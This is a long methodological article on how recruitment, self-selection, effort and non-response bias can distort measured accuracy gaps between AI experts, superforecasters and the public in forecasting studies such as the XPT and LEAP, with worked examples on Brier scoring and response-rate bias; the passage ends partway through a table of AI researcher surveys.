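# Self-selection, recruitment and effort differences among participants in AI forecasting comparisons

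## What these comparisons measure and how their participants can distort them

In an AI forecasting comparison, two or more groups of people predict the same developments in artificial intelligence, and researchers compare the groups' accuracy. One group usually consists of AI specialists and another of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. Some studies add members of the public. Participants might predict, for instance, what score the best AI system will reach on a certain mathematics test by the end of 2027. When the date arrives, the question "resolves", meaning that the researchers look up the answer. They then score each forecast against it and average the scores within each group. The difference between two groups' averages is the accuracy gap.

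The forecasters in these comparisons are volunteers. Organizers chose whom to invite, many of those invited never took part, and those who did differed in how hard they worked and how long they stayed. Any of these factors can produce a measured gap between two populations that forecast equally well, yet readers take such gaps as evidence about whose view of AI to trust.

### The two main studies

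The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The tournament had 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, of which 38 now have known outcomes, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions ranged from AI test scores a few years away to the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with FRI, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. Answers to questions that ran past 2030 would come too late to award prizes for accuracy, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal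 scoring.

The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These medians come from only 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that both groups might be wrong, but that they were compared because a policy debate needs some reference set of probabilities to start from.

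The same institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and asks its members five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the membership after three rounds: 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The questions range from the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI to whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. A fourth round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and the valuations and hiring of technology companies. Members receive a fee for each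 survey and can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three rounds, the experts expected slightly more progress than the superforecasters did.

Large one-off surveys of AI researchers, most of which sample authors from the leading machine-learning conferences, include no superforecasters. Measuring the gap between researchers and superforecasters therefore requires comparing a survey's results with another study's.

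### Who belongs to each group

Murphy and colleagues use "superforecaster" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They also use it for high scorers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Organisers pick domain experts for their credentials or work in the field, without first testing how well they forecast. In the XPT, the label depends on the question, so a nuclear specialist is a domain expert on nuclear war and a non-domain expert on AI.

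The comparison is uneven because organisers choose superforecasters for accuracy measured mostly on other subjects, and experts for their knowledge of AI. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, or to long-range forecasts.

Effective Altruism (EA) appears repeatedly in the recruitment data of both studies. It is a philosophical and social movement that aims to direct resources towards improving the world, and some of its members work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Murphy and colleagues define affiliation broadly, counting anyone who has had funding ties to the movement or whose employer has, anyone who endorses it publicly or describes themselves as close to it, and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Because this definition includes some people who would not call themselves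 effective altruists, they treat the resulting share as an upper bound.

A surplus of EA-affiliated experts could plausibly raise a group's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Its effect on forecasts of test scores is less obvious, since a person can expect fast progress and little danger, or the reverse.

### How the scoring works

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, recalls giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the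 Navier–Stokes problem. If that counts as a yes, Todd's Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.16, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the honest number. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to proper rules. (Many LEAP questions ask for a range of values instead of one probability; for those the organisers need a different formula.)

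If *p* is the true probability of the event, the second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the part of the score that skill can't remove. It is large for a coin toss and small for a near-certainty. A group that answered more of the coin-toss questions would look worse for that reason alone, so researchers compare groups on the same questions.

### Three questions behind one gap

Todd's recent article also turns a gap between groups into a ranking. According to the article, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Even if that ranking is right, it doesn't settle what a reader may conclude, because people use such a gap to answer at least three questions, and how participants came to be in the study matters differently for each.

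One question is whether AI expertise causes accuracy, meaning whether the same person would forecast AI better after ten years in the field than without them. Comparing experts with superforecasters can't answer this, even if every member of both groups took part, because the groups also differ in forecasting practice, in their interest in the subject and probably in much else. Researchers would need experts and non-experts who were alike in everything else that affects accuracy, including the time they spent on the survey. Self-selection biases the comparison both when people choose AI as a career and when they choose to join the study.

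Another question is whether the typical expert is more accurate than the typical generalist. The causes of any difference don't matter here, so if experts forecast well only because AI attracts people who are good with numbers, that advantage still counts. But the participants must resemble the populations they represent, and the concern is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who take part differ from those who were invited and didn't. Superforecasters don't represent typical generalists well, because most of them earned the title by beating 98% of other entrants. Experts could therefore tie with superforecasters and still be far more accurate than generalists overall.

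Decision-makers have the more practical question of which available panel to consult. Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP for this use and aimed their invitations at the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to ask. A minister choosing between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters does not need either group to represent a wider population. If only unusually well-informed experts answer the surveys, the minister benefits from their forecasts. Self-selection becomes a problem when the minister consults people whose forecasts were not scored, such as a famous professor who ignored LEAP's invitation. The minister would also probably use a group's median forecast rather than one member's. In the XPT, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, so the accuracy gap between the groups' average members may be the wrong one to use for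 this choice.

Murphy and colleagues hope their answer will also apply to long-range forecasts. Policymakers could then rely on the forecasters who prove most accurate over short periods when they weigh predictions that no one can check yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the field does not yet have the resolved forecasts this would require. The choice of panels now includes teams of AI bots. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

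### From eligible to scored

People can drop out or change at each of the five steps between the population and the final average. A machine-learning researcher at an AI company, for example, must first be eligible under the organisers' definition of an expert. LEAP's definition includes economists and think-tank staff, most of whom would be left out of a survey of conference authors. The organisers must then invite her, which they can do only if she is on their sampling frame, the list from which they draw invitations. LEAP's staff found industry people through contributions to leading AI models and employment at heavily funded companies, so a good engineer at an obscure firm might never be invited.

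Experts can also select themselves by deciding whether to enrol. Murphy and colleagues report that 280 of the 4,013 experts on their expanded lists, about 7%, completed at least one survey. (The full panel of 339 includes people who came in by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation.) The share was 11% among policy specialists and 3.5% among industry professionals. By contrast, LEAP's staff invited 67 superforecasters, and the panel has 60. Because so few of the listed experts took part, those who did could differ greatly from the rest without anyone noticing, though low uptake does not prove that they do. The 60 superforecasters, as a group, cannot differ much from the 67 who were invited.

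Once enrolled, our researcher has to put time into her forecasts. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts "rushed". To be scored, she also has to stay in the study and have answered the questions that resolve. The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

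Being eligible, invited, enrolled and still present all determine *who* ends up in the average. The work determines how good a forecast each of those people hands in. This suggests a way to break down the gap. For each group, call the average score that the whole population would get, at some ordinary level of effort, the population score. The selection effect is how far the people who end up in the average would differ from that score at the same ordinary effort. The effort effect is the further change that comes from their actual effort. Then, leaving luck aside:

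observed gap = population gap + (experts' selection effect − superforecasters' selection effect) + (experts' effort effect − superforecasters' effort effect)

The formula is true by definition, but it shows that only *differences* between the groups distort the gap. If keen, well-informed people are over-represented among experts and superforecasters to the same degree, and this improves both averages equally, the gap is still correct even though both averages are wrong. The formula also helps distinguish the uses described above. Someone asking about typical experts and generalists needs only the population gap, for properly chosen populations. The minister can use the observed gap as it is, provided that the panel keeps recruiting and working in the same way. Even the population gap is not enough to answer the question of cause.

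In a made-up example, experts and superforecasters are equally skilled. Half of each population would put 70% on each of a set of AI milestones, the other half would put 40%, and all the milestones then happen. The 70% forecasts score 0.09 and the 40% forecasts 0.36, so each population averages 0.225 and there is no gap between them. However, the more bullish experts are three times as likely to join the comparison as the other experts, while both kinds of superforecaster are equally likely to join. The superforecasters who join also do extra research, which moves each of their forecasts ten percentage points towards the truth.

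| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (experts − superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, ordinary effort | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Participants, ordinary effort | 0.158 | 0.225 | −0.068 |
| Participants, actual effort | 0.158 | 0.145 | +0.013 |

The superforecasters come out slightly ahead, but only because they did extra research. Without it, the experts would have looked clearly better, purely because of who joined. These two sizeable distortions nearly cancel, so a near-tie in a real study does not guarantee that its recruitment and effort were balanced.

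Whether selection makes the experts look better or worse also depends on which milestones happen. If none had happened, the same bullish recruits would have averaged 0.408 at ordinary effort, compared with 0.325 for the superforecasters, and readers would have concluded that the experts were worse.

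## Choosing and recruiting the experts and the superforecasters

Organisers of a forecasting comparison can pick people for their past accuracy, their credentials or their stated views. They usually name each group after the trait they picked for, but its members share other traits too. Superforecasters, for example, are accurate, but they also volunteered to forecast and kept at it for months. These other traits can cause an accuracy gap between groups.

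### Past accuracy

Most superforecasters earned the title in the Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams that competed in the IARPA tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete psychological and political tests that took two hours on average. Of those admitted, 83% were men and 64% had some postgraduate training, and their average age was 36.

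The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012. Forecasters had to answer at least 25 questions to be paid, and most answered many more. When the season ended, the researchers gave the name "superforecasters" to the 60 people with the best scores, whom they describe as the top 2%. Anyone who disliked the work could have left before then. Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of superforecasters, has since added the best performers from its public site, Good Judgment Open. Both the XPT and LEAP recruited through this company, so their superforecasters had volunteered for forecasting at least twice.

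Persistence also improved a forecaster's rank. The project scored forecasts for each day that a question stayed open, and people could change their answers whenever they liked. Suppose two forecasters who are equally good at reading the news both say 60% on a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes. After 50 days something happens that would move either of them to 90%, but only one logs in to change her forecast. She ranks higher because her average Brier score is 0.085, halfway between 0.16 and 0.01, while his stays at 0.16.

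Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list activity (the number of forecasts and logins, and the time spent on the site) among the possible signs of a skilled forecaster. LEAP members, however, can edit a forecast only for a short time after a survey comes out, so a habit of returning to old questions helps them much less. Diligence may still help them if it leads them to do more research before they answer.

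A group picked for high scores will also contain people who were lucky. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about eleven of them will get at least nine right, and an organiser who saw only the scores might think they were skilled. On the next ten tosses they will average about five. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs to some degree whenever luck affected the scores used to pick the group.

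Forecasting scores mix luck with skill, so the expected fall is smaller. Let *ρ* be the correlation between people's scores in one season and their scores in the next, assuming that they work in the same way in both. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% in the first season average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the whole field. In the next season their expected lead is

*ρ* × 2.4 standard deviations.

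If *ρ* is 0.5, they keep half of their lead. If it is zero, as with the coin tosses, they keep none.

Mellers and her colleagues found no such fall. In the second season the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, their first-week forecasts averaged 0.25, compared with 0.38 or more for ordinary teams, and their last-week forecasts averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16. (These scores run from 0 to 2 because the project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so on yes-or-no questions they are twice those from the formula given earlier.) A follow-up article, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015), reported that the superforecasters' accuracy had not regressed to the mean two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

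This is good evidence of skill, but luck may still have affected the original ranking. Between the two seasons, the researchers put all 60 superforecasters into five elite teams of twelve, where they could trade information with other top scorers. Working in these teams may have improved their accuracy by about as much as regression to the mean worsened it. Since no top scorers stayed in ordinary teams, we can't tell from the second season how large either effect was. The 2015 article attributes the superforecasters' performance to their abilities, practised skills, motivation and enriched surroundings, and concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created". LEAP collects forecasts by survey, without elite teams, so its superforecasters may have lost some of the benefit of those enriched surroundings.

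The superforecasters also have to forecast AI rather than geopolitics. The formula above still works if *ρ* stands for the correlation between a person's geopolitical scores and later scores on AI questions. At a made-up value of 0.3, the superforecasters would lead the original volunteers by about 0.7 standard deviations on AI. That is a respectable lead over other graduates who liked forecasting, but it doesn't show how the superforecasters compare with AI specialists. The correlation may also have weakened over time, since anyone who earned the title in the first season had held it for 13 years when LEAP began.

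### Credentials and the open call

Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise from forecasting skill. They write that an organiser can identify an expert from a CV but needs a record of scored forecasts to identify a skilled forecaster.

The XPT's organisers recruited experts mainly through an open call. They started with a short online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, where people could leave an email address. The form described a contest in which subject-matter experts and superforecasters would team up and compete on how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasive their reasons were. That would appeal to people who enjoy competition and argument, and perhaps put off others who know just as much.

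The organisers then contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant university departments, and academic and corporate research labs. They also asked their professional contacts to forward the invitation, and advertised on blogs, Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum. Applicants filled in a longer form, which included questions about their views on existential risk.

About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. They also wanted the number of experts on each subject to roughly match the number of questions on it, and AI had the most questions. The final 80 were 32 AI experts, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 experts on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and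 9 on climate.

The experts' credentials varied a lot. The organisers had invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and encouraged people who weren't sure they qualified to apply anyway. The experts they chose included well-published AI researchers from leading labs, think-tank generalists and graduate students. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The expert group therefore leaned towards people who work on catastrophe itself. Engineers who train large AI models could also be called "experts", but they would be a rather different group.

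The organisers' call for participants on the EA Forum asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours in all, which is a lot for a senior researcher who runs a lab. In exchange, they offered payment that depended on engagement and accuracy, and training that had improved forecasters' accuracy in a randomised trial. Their first listed reason to join, though, was that participants would have an impact by helping society understand matters that could affect many generations.

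Three endorsements supported the recruitment effort. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism (EA) movement, called the tournament a "very high-impact activity". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, said he expected to fund later work of this kind, and that he was sharing this to help subject-matter experts decide whether to take part. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose team ran the tournament, wrote about testing human judgment in areas that some sceptics had dismissed as impossible to forecast.

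A reader who already admires MacAskill might well give up 40 hours on his recommendation. A machine-learning researcher who regards talk of human extinction as a distraction could take the same recommendation as a sign that the tournament was meant for other people, and the application form's questions about existential risk would probably not change their mind. This is a guess about motives, and scientists who heard of the tournament from a colleague may never have seen the endorsements. Organisers could test the guess by sending invitations with endorsements to a random half of a list and invitations without them to the other half, then comparing the views of those who sign up.

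In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called the experts "in many ways a convenience sample" of people who were interested in a four-month project, and said that they did not represent experts in the United States or the world. He described the recruitment as "somewhat ad hoc". He also accepted as fair the criticism that the experts were more closely tied to EA, and perhaps younger, than the people most readers would picture. Next time, he would like to select about 2,000 people by a specific rule, sample from them, and explain how the participants related to that larger group. His example was Katja Grace's work at AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys start from a list of computer science authors. He added that dropout and lack of effort would still be problems.

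Because the XPT did not recruit its experts from a list, nobody knows how many saw the call and ignored it, so nobody can calculate what share took part. The application form included questions about applicants' views, so the organisers could compare the answers of the 80 people they chose with those of the 420 or so they did not choose. This would show whether the screening shifted the group's opinions, but not how applicants differed from experts who never applied.

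### Credentials and a defined list

LEAP's staff started from lists much like the one Karger wanted. Murphy and colleagues set criteria for four kinds of expert and found 1,773 people who met them.

| Category | Main sources of the initial list | People on initial list | People on expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The 200 most-cited AI authors; 100 highly cited authors at an early or middle stage of their careers; lead authors of the top-rated papers at two leading conferences | 454 | 719 |
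| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth; members of the US Economic Experts Panel | 391 | 773 |
| Industry | Core contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | 561 | 1,640 |
| Policy | Up to five research staff from each of 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them | 367 | 881 |

The staff also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and sorted them into the four categories.

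Each rule selects for something besides knowledge of AI. Citations take years to build up, so the staff added younger authors and divided their citation counts by the age of each paper. The literature search behind the citation lists covered 42 topics, including reinforcement learning, earthquake warning systems and mineral prospecting. Someone could therefore be among the most-cited authors in AI without following large language models, the subject of many of LEAP's questions.

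The industry list included only companies whose employees LEAP could identify. The business database that LEAP used for well-funded companies had no contact details for three of the ten companies that had raised the most money, or for seven of the next twenty. LEAP had hoped to list 550 people from this source but found 370. If secretive companies have the best-informed employees, the absence of those employees could make industry experts look less accurate than they are.

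Too few of the people on the initial lists agreed to take part, so the staff more than doubled the lists, to 4,013 names. They added professors from ten leading computer science departments, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI, and many more employees of the same labs and companies. They also selected another 20 people from each think tank where no more than a tenth of those invited had responded. This brings in more people from institutions that would otherwise be barely represented, but those who join are still the ones willing to answer surveys.

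Adding people to the panel later also makes it harder to say whom it represents. Murphy and colleagues deal with this by treating the initial lists as the population they want to describe. The later recruits' forecasts still count towards the results, but their traits don't affect how that population is defined.

A further 172 invitations came from referrals. LEAP's staff asked experts to name two people they would mostly agree with and two they would mostly disagree with, and let them suggest others. Asking for opponents is a sensible precaution because referrals tend to fill a panel with friends and allies, but it works only if the opponents accept about as often as the allies do. To qualify, a referred person had to meet the rules of another category or have more than 1,000 academic citations (more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). These conditions removed only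 seven of the referred people who enrolled.

After people enrolled, the staff regrouped them by their current main job. The industry lists produced 57 participants, but the final industry group has 76, partly because some computer scientists found through their papers turned out to work at AI companies. Anyone comparing academics with industry researchers needs to know whether a study groups people by how they were recruited or by their current main job.

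The choice among the four kinds of expert has made little difference to the forecasts so far. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring for organisers who worry about where to draw the boundary of "expert". It is less reassuring about selection in general, because everyone in the four groups had agreed to answer long monthly surveys, and the groups, with 68 to 119 members each, are too small to reveal modest differences.

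LEAP's public group went through a similar filter. The staff first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in the institute's earlier projects, some of which had lasted several weeks. These people are probably more persistent than most of the public, and in that respect closer to the superforecasters.

### Stated views

Organisers can also build groups out of people who disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute describes an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants, half of them sceptical about the risk from AI and half concerned. When it began, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. (The definition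 covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover.)

The organisers recruited the sceptics from XPT participants who had given very low probabilities of extinction from AI. For the concerned side, they asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the wider EA community to recommend others who could argue the case thoughtfully. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that they did this partly in response to critics who thought the XPT's experts had not been the best representatives of concern about AI.

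| | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9 | 0 |
| Domain experts | 2 | 11 |

The project can't separate the effect of a person's view from the effect of being a superforecaster, because one cell in the table is empty and another contains only two people. For example, the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet their deadlines more often and answer more emails. The institute suggests that they may be more conscientious, but one would expect the same habits of top performers in a forecasting tournament, whatever they thought about AI. The sceptics had also taken part in the XPT and were used to this sort of work.

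The same difficulty will return in 2030, when most of the project's shorter-range questions resolve. If the sceptics turn out to be more accurate, the results will equally support the conclusion that scepticism about AI risk goes with good judgment and the conclusion that superforecasters are better than experts at forecasting AI.

Choosing people for their views also fixes the size of the disagreement in advance, so the 250-fold difference between the medians can't show how divided experts or superforecasters are in general. The project aimed instead to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk, and it makes sense to look for those by bringing together thoughtful people who disagree strongly. By the end the medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20%.

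### Matching the method to the question

None of the three methods can show on its own whether AI expertise *causes* accuracy, but combining credentials with past accuracy comes closer. Researchers could give AI specialists and people from other fields the same forecasting test on a subject such as geopolitics, then compare how accurately specialists and non-specialists with similar scores forecast AI. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal by the XPT's designers, describes a related idea for teams. Organisers would build one team from the people with the best track records among those who know enough about the subject, and another from the most knowledgeable people among those who forecast well enough.

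The obstacle to matching experts with superforecasters on accuracy is the time and effort needed to measure it. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%. Many AI professors are unlikely to complete such a long test. More would probably agree to a short one, but luck would then have a large effect on which participants appeared similarly accurate.

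To compare the *typical* expert with the typical generalist, researchers need to select experts by their credentials, applying a written rule to a list drawn up before they send invitations. They need to choose generalists in the same way, for instance by sampling graduates in other professions, rather than use superforecasters as stand-ins. If they extend the lists later, they should report results for the original lists separately so that readers can see whether the additions made a difference.

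Past accuracy, preferably on AI questions, is the most useful information for an official deciding which panel to consult. LEAP could rank forecasters by accuracy as its questions resolve. Anyone using that ranking should pick the best forecasters on one set of questions and judge them on another, since some may have done well on the first set by luck. They should also keep the working conditions the same, because part of the forecasters' accuracy may come from their teammates.

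The official may want more than accuracy. The XPT's designers expected superforecasters to predict better than specialists, but suspected that specialists would be better at identifying which early events would signal a coming danger. They presented both expectations as educated guesses. An official who mainly needs a list of warning signs would therefore have some reason to choose people by their credentials.

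Selecting participants by their stated views is right for a study of *why people disagree*, provided that the organisers fill all four cells of the table above. To find risk-concerned superforecasters and sceptical experts, they could search the forecasts that LEAP and the XPT have already collected, then recruit both sides by the same route. If they can't find enough concerned superforecasters, they could compare only sceptical and concerned experts, which would at least show how people with similar credentials come to differ.

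## Checking whether risk-concerned or sceptical people take part more often

Responses from a carefully chosen list of experts can still give a distorted picture if the people who accept the invitation think differently from those who ignore it. In surveys about AI, the usual worry is that risk-concerned people, who give a high probability to catastrophe from AI, are more likely to respond than sceptics, who give it a low one. Organisers rarely learn what non-participants think, so most of the evidence is indirect.

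### How unequal willingness shifts an average

Suppose that every person in a group has a forecast *f*, which they would give if they took part, and a probability *r* of taking part. Each person counts towards the final average only with probability *r*, so in a large group the participants' average forecast comes to about

mean(*r* × *f*) / mean(*r*).

The covariance of *r* and *f* is mean(*r* × *f*) − mean(*r*) × mean(*f*). It is positive when people with high forecasts are also more willing to take part. Subtracting the whole group's average, mean(*f*), from the participants' average leaves

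bias = cov(*r*, *f*) / mean(*r*).

In an invented panel of 1,000 experts, a quarter expect fast AI progress and would give some milestone a 40% probability. The others would give it 10%. The response rate is 20% among the fast-progress experts and 10% among the others. If everyone answered, the average forecast would be 17.5%. Instead, 50 fast-progress experts and 75 others answer, and their average is 22%, which is 4.5 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same bias, since the covariance between response rate and forecast is 0.5625 points and the average response rate is 0.125.

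Doubling both response rates, to 40% and 20%, would leave the bias at 4.5 points, because the fast-progress experts would still be twice as likely to respond. A low response rate is therefore not evidence of bias in itself. It does leave room for a large one, which is easier to see from another form of the same equation:

bias = (1 − uptake) × (participants' average − non-participants' average).

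If the people who join a panel would forecast 20 points higher than those who don't, the panel's average would be higher than the average for everyone invited. The gap would be almost 19 points with an uptake of 7%, roughly that of LEAP's experts, and about 2 points with an uptake of 90%, like that of LEAP's superforecasters.

LEAP and the XPT mostly report medians, which uneven participation affects differently. The median of the invented panel is 10% whether everyone answers or only the 125 do, because the fast-progress experts make up only 40% of those 125. If they responded more than three times as often as the others, they would be the majority of respondents and the median would jump to 40%. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the median of a real panel moves in smaller steps.

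### Who joined LEAP and the XPT

Unusually, LEAP has lists against which anyone can count the participants. In the figures below, which come from Murphy and colleagues, "experts" means the people on the expanded lists.

| Group | Listed or invited | Took part | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
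| All listed experts | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |

Industry staff make up 41% of the people on the expert lists but only 20% of those who took part. Fame seems to have mattered little, since 12 of the 173 people on *TIME*'s lists of influential figures in AI joined, also about 7%.

These rates are approximate. The table leaves out 59 of the panel's 339 experts, many of whom presumably came through referrals, so as many as a third of the 172 referred people may have joined. That would be several times the rate for people on the lists. The table also counts people under the category in which the staff first found them. If the industry group were counted after the regrouping by current job, its uptake would rise to 4.6%.

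The superforecasters' 90% is a share of the 67 people LEAP's staff found through Good Judgment Inc. and the Forecasting Research Institute itself. If the staff mainly approached people who had worked on the institute's earlier projects, much of the self-selection happened before the invitations went out. The 60 members would then represent the 67 very well but superforecasters in general less well.

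Murphy and colleagues also compared the experts on the initial lists with those who answered the first survey. Their figures can be used to estimate the relative joining rate, which is the rate at which people with some trait joined divided by the rate for people without it. If a share *s* of the invitees and a share *t* of the respondents have the trait, the first rate is proportional to *t*/*s* and the second to (1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*). About 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents had EA ties, so the relative joining rate for people with EA ties is (0.28/0.14) ÷ (0.72/0.86), or about 2.4.

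| Trait | Invitees | Respondents | Relative joining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to EA | 14% | 28% | 2.4 |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 1.1 |
| Is a man | 77% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Has over ten years' experience | 56% | 50% | 0.8 |

An expert with EA ties was thus more than twice as likely to join as one without, while an employee of a top lab (one of the ten that developed the 20 models trained with the most computing power) was less than half as likely to join as other experts. Both figures are approximate, partly because some respondents were recruited later and were not on the initial lists. Differences between professions may also explain part of the EA figure, since policy specialists joined three times as often as industry staff. If policy specialists are more likely than industry staff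 to have EA ties, the panel's EA share would rise even if those ties did not affect willingness to join within each profession.

The shift in a group's average forecast that comes from one over-represented trait is

(*t* − *s*) × (average forecast of people with the trait − average forecast of people without it).

If experts with EA ties put ten points more on some milestone than other experts do, their overrepresentation raises the panel's average by 1.4 points. If lab staff also put ten points more on it, their absence lowers the average by one point, and the two errors nearly cancel. These modest shifts fit Murphy and colleagues' finding that the headline results barely changed when they reweighted the panel to match the initial lists.

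The XPT's two groups differed much more in their contact with EA. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also reported far more hours of work on existential risk.

Without a list of eligible experts to compare against, the 42% figure cannot show whether EA members were over-represented among the XPT's experts. People who study existential risk for a living have many ties to EA, so a perfectly representative sample of that small field might have produced a similar figure, though a sample of machine-learning researchers almost certainly would not. The 42% also doesn't show that the XPT leaned further towards EA than LEAP did with its 28%, because the XPT figure is based on going to a meetup and LEAP used a broad definition.

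The experts and superforecasters in the XPT differed in more than expertise. Some of the gap between their median estimates of extinction from AI could reflect which community people belonged to. Comparing the roughly 34 experts who had been to an EA meetup with the 46 or so who had not would give some idea of how much. The same comparison among superforecasters would rest on about eight people who had attended one. Spending months on what feels like unpaid work about human extinction is also normal for a superforecaster but unusual for most scientists, and the scientists who agree to it may also be more open to unusual ideas about the future. This is speculation, but such an effect would apply even to experts who have never heard of EA.

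### EA ties as a sign of concern about risk

LEAP's comparison is the best available check on the views of the people who joined, because staff could look for EA ties even among people who never replied. But EA ties are only a rough guide to concern about AI. Under LEAP's broad definition, an economist at a think tank that once accepted EA funding counts as affiliated whatever she thinks about AI, and a professor with no connection to EA counts as unaffiliated even if he fears a catastrophe.

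Made-up figures show how this can mislead in both directions. Suppose 60% of the experts with EA ties are risk-concerned, compared with 20% of the others. If 14% of the group has EA ties, 26% of the group is risk-concerned. If 28% has EA ties, 31% is risk-concerned. Doubling the EA share therefore adds only about six points. But this assumes that the unaffiliated experts who joined have the same views as those who didn't. If risk-concerned people without EA ties were twice as likely to join as other unaffiliated experts, 41% of the panel would be risk-concerned, and the EA share would still be 28%.

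The staff may also have been able to ask only people who enrolled whether they felt close to EA. If so, they would have found more ties among participants than among equally affiliated people who did not take part, and the true relative joining rate would be below 2.4.

### Evidence from surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have worried about this problem since their first large surveys on the future of AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. Response rates ranged from 10% to 65% across the groups.

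| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
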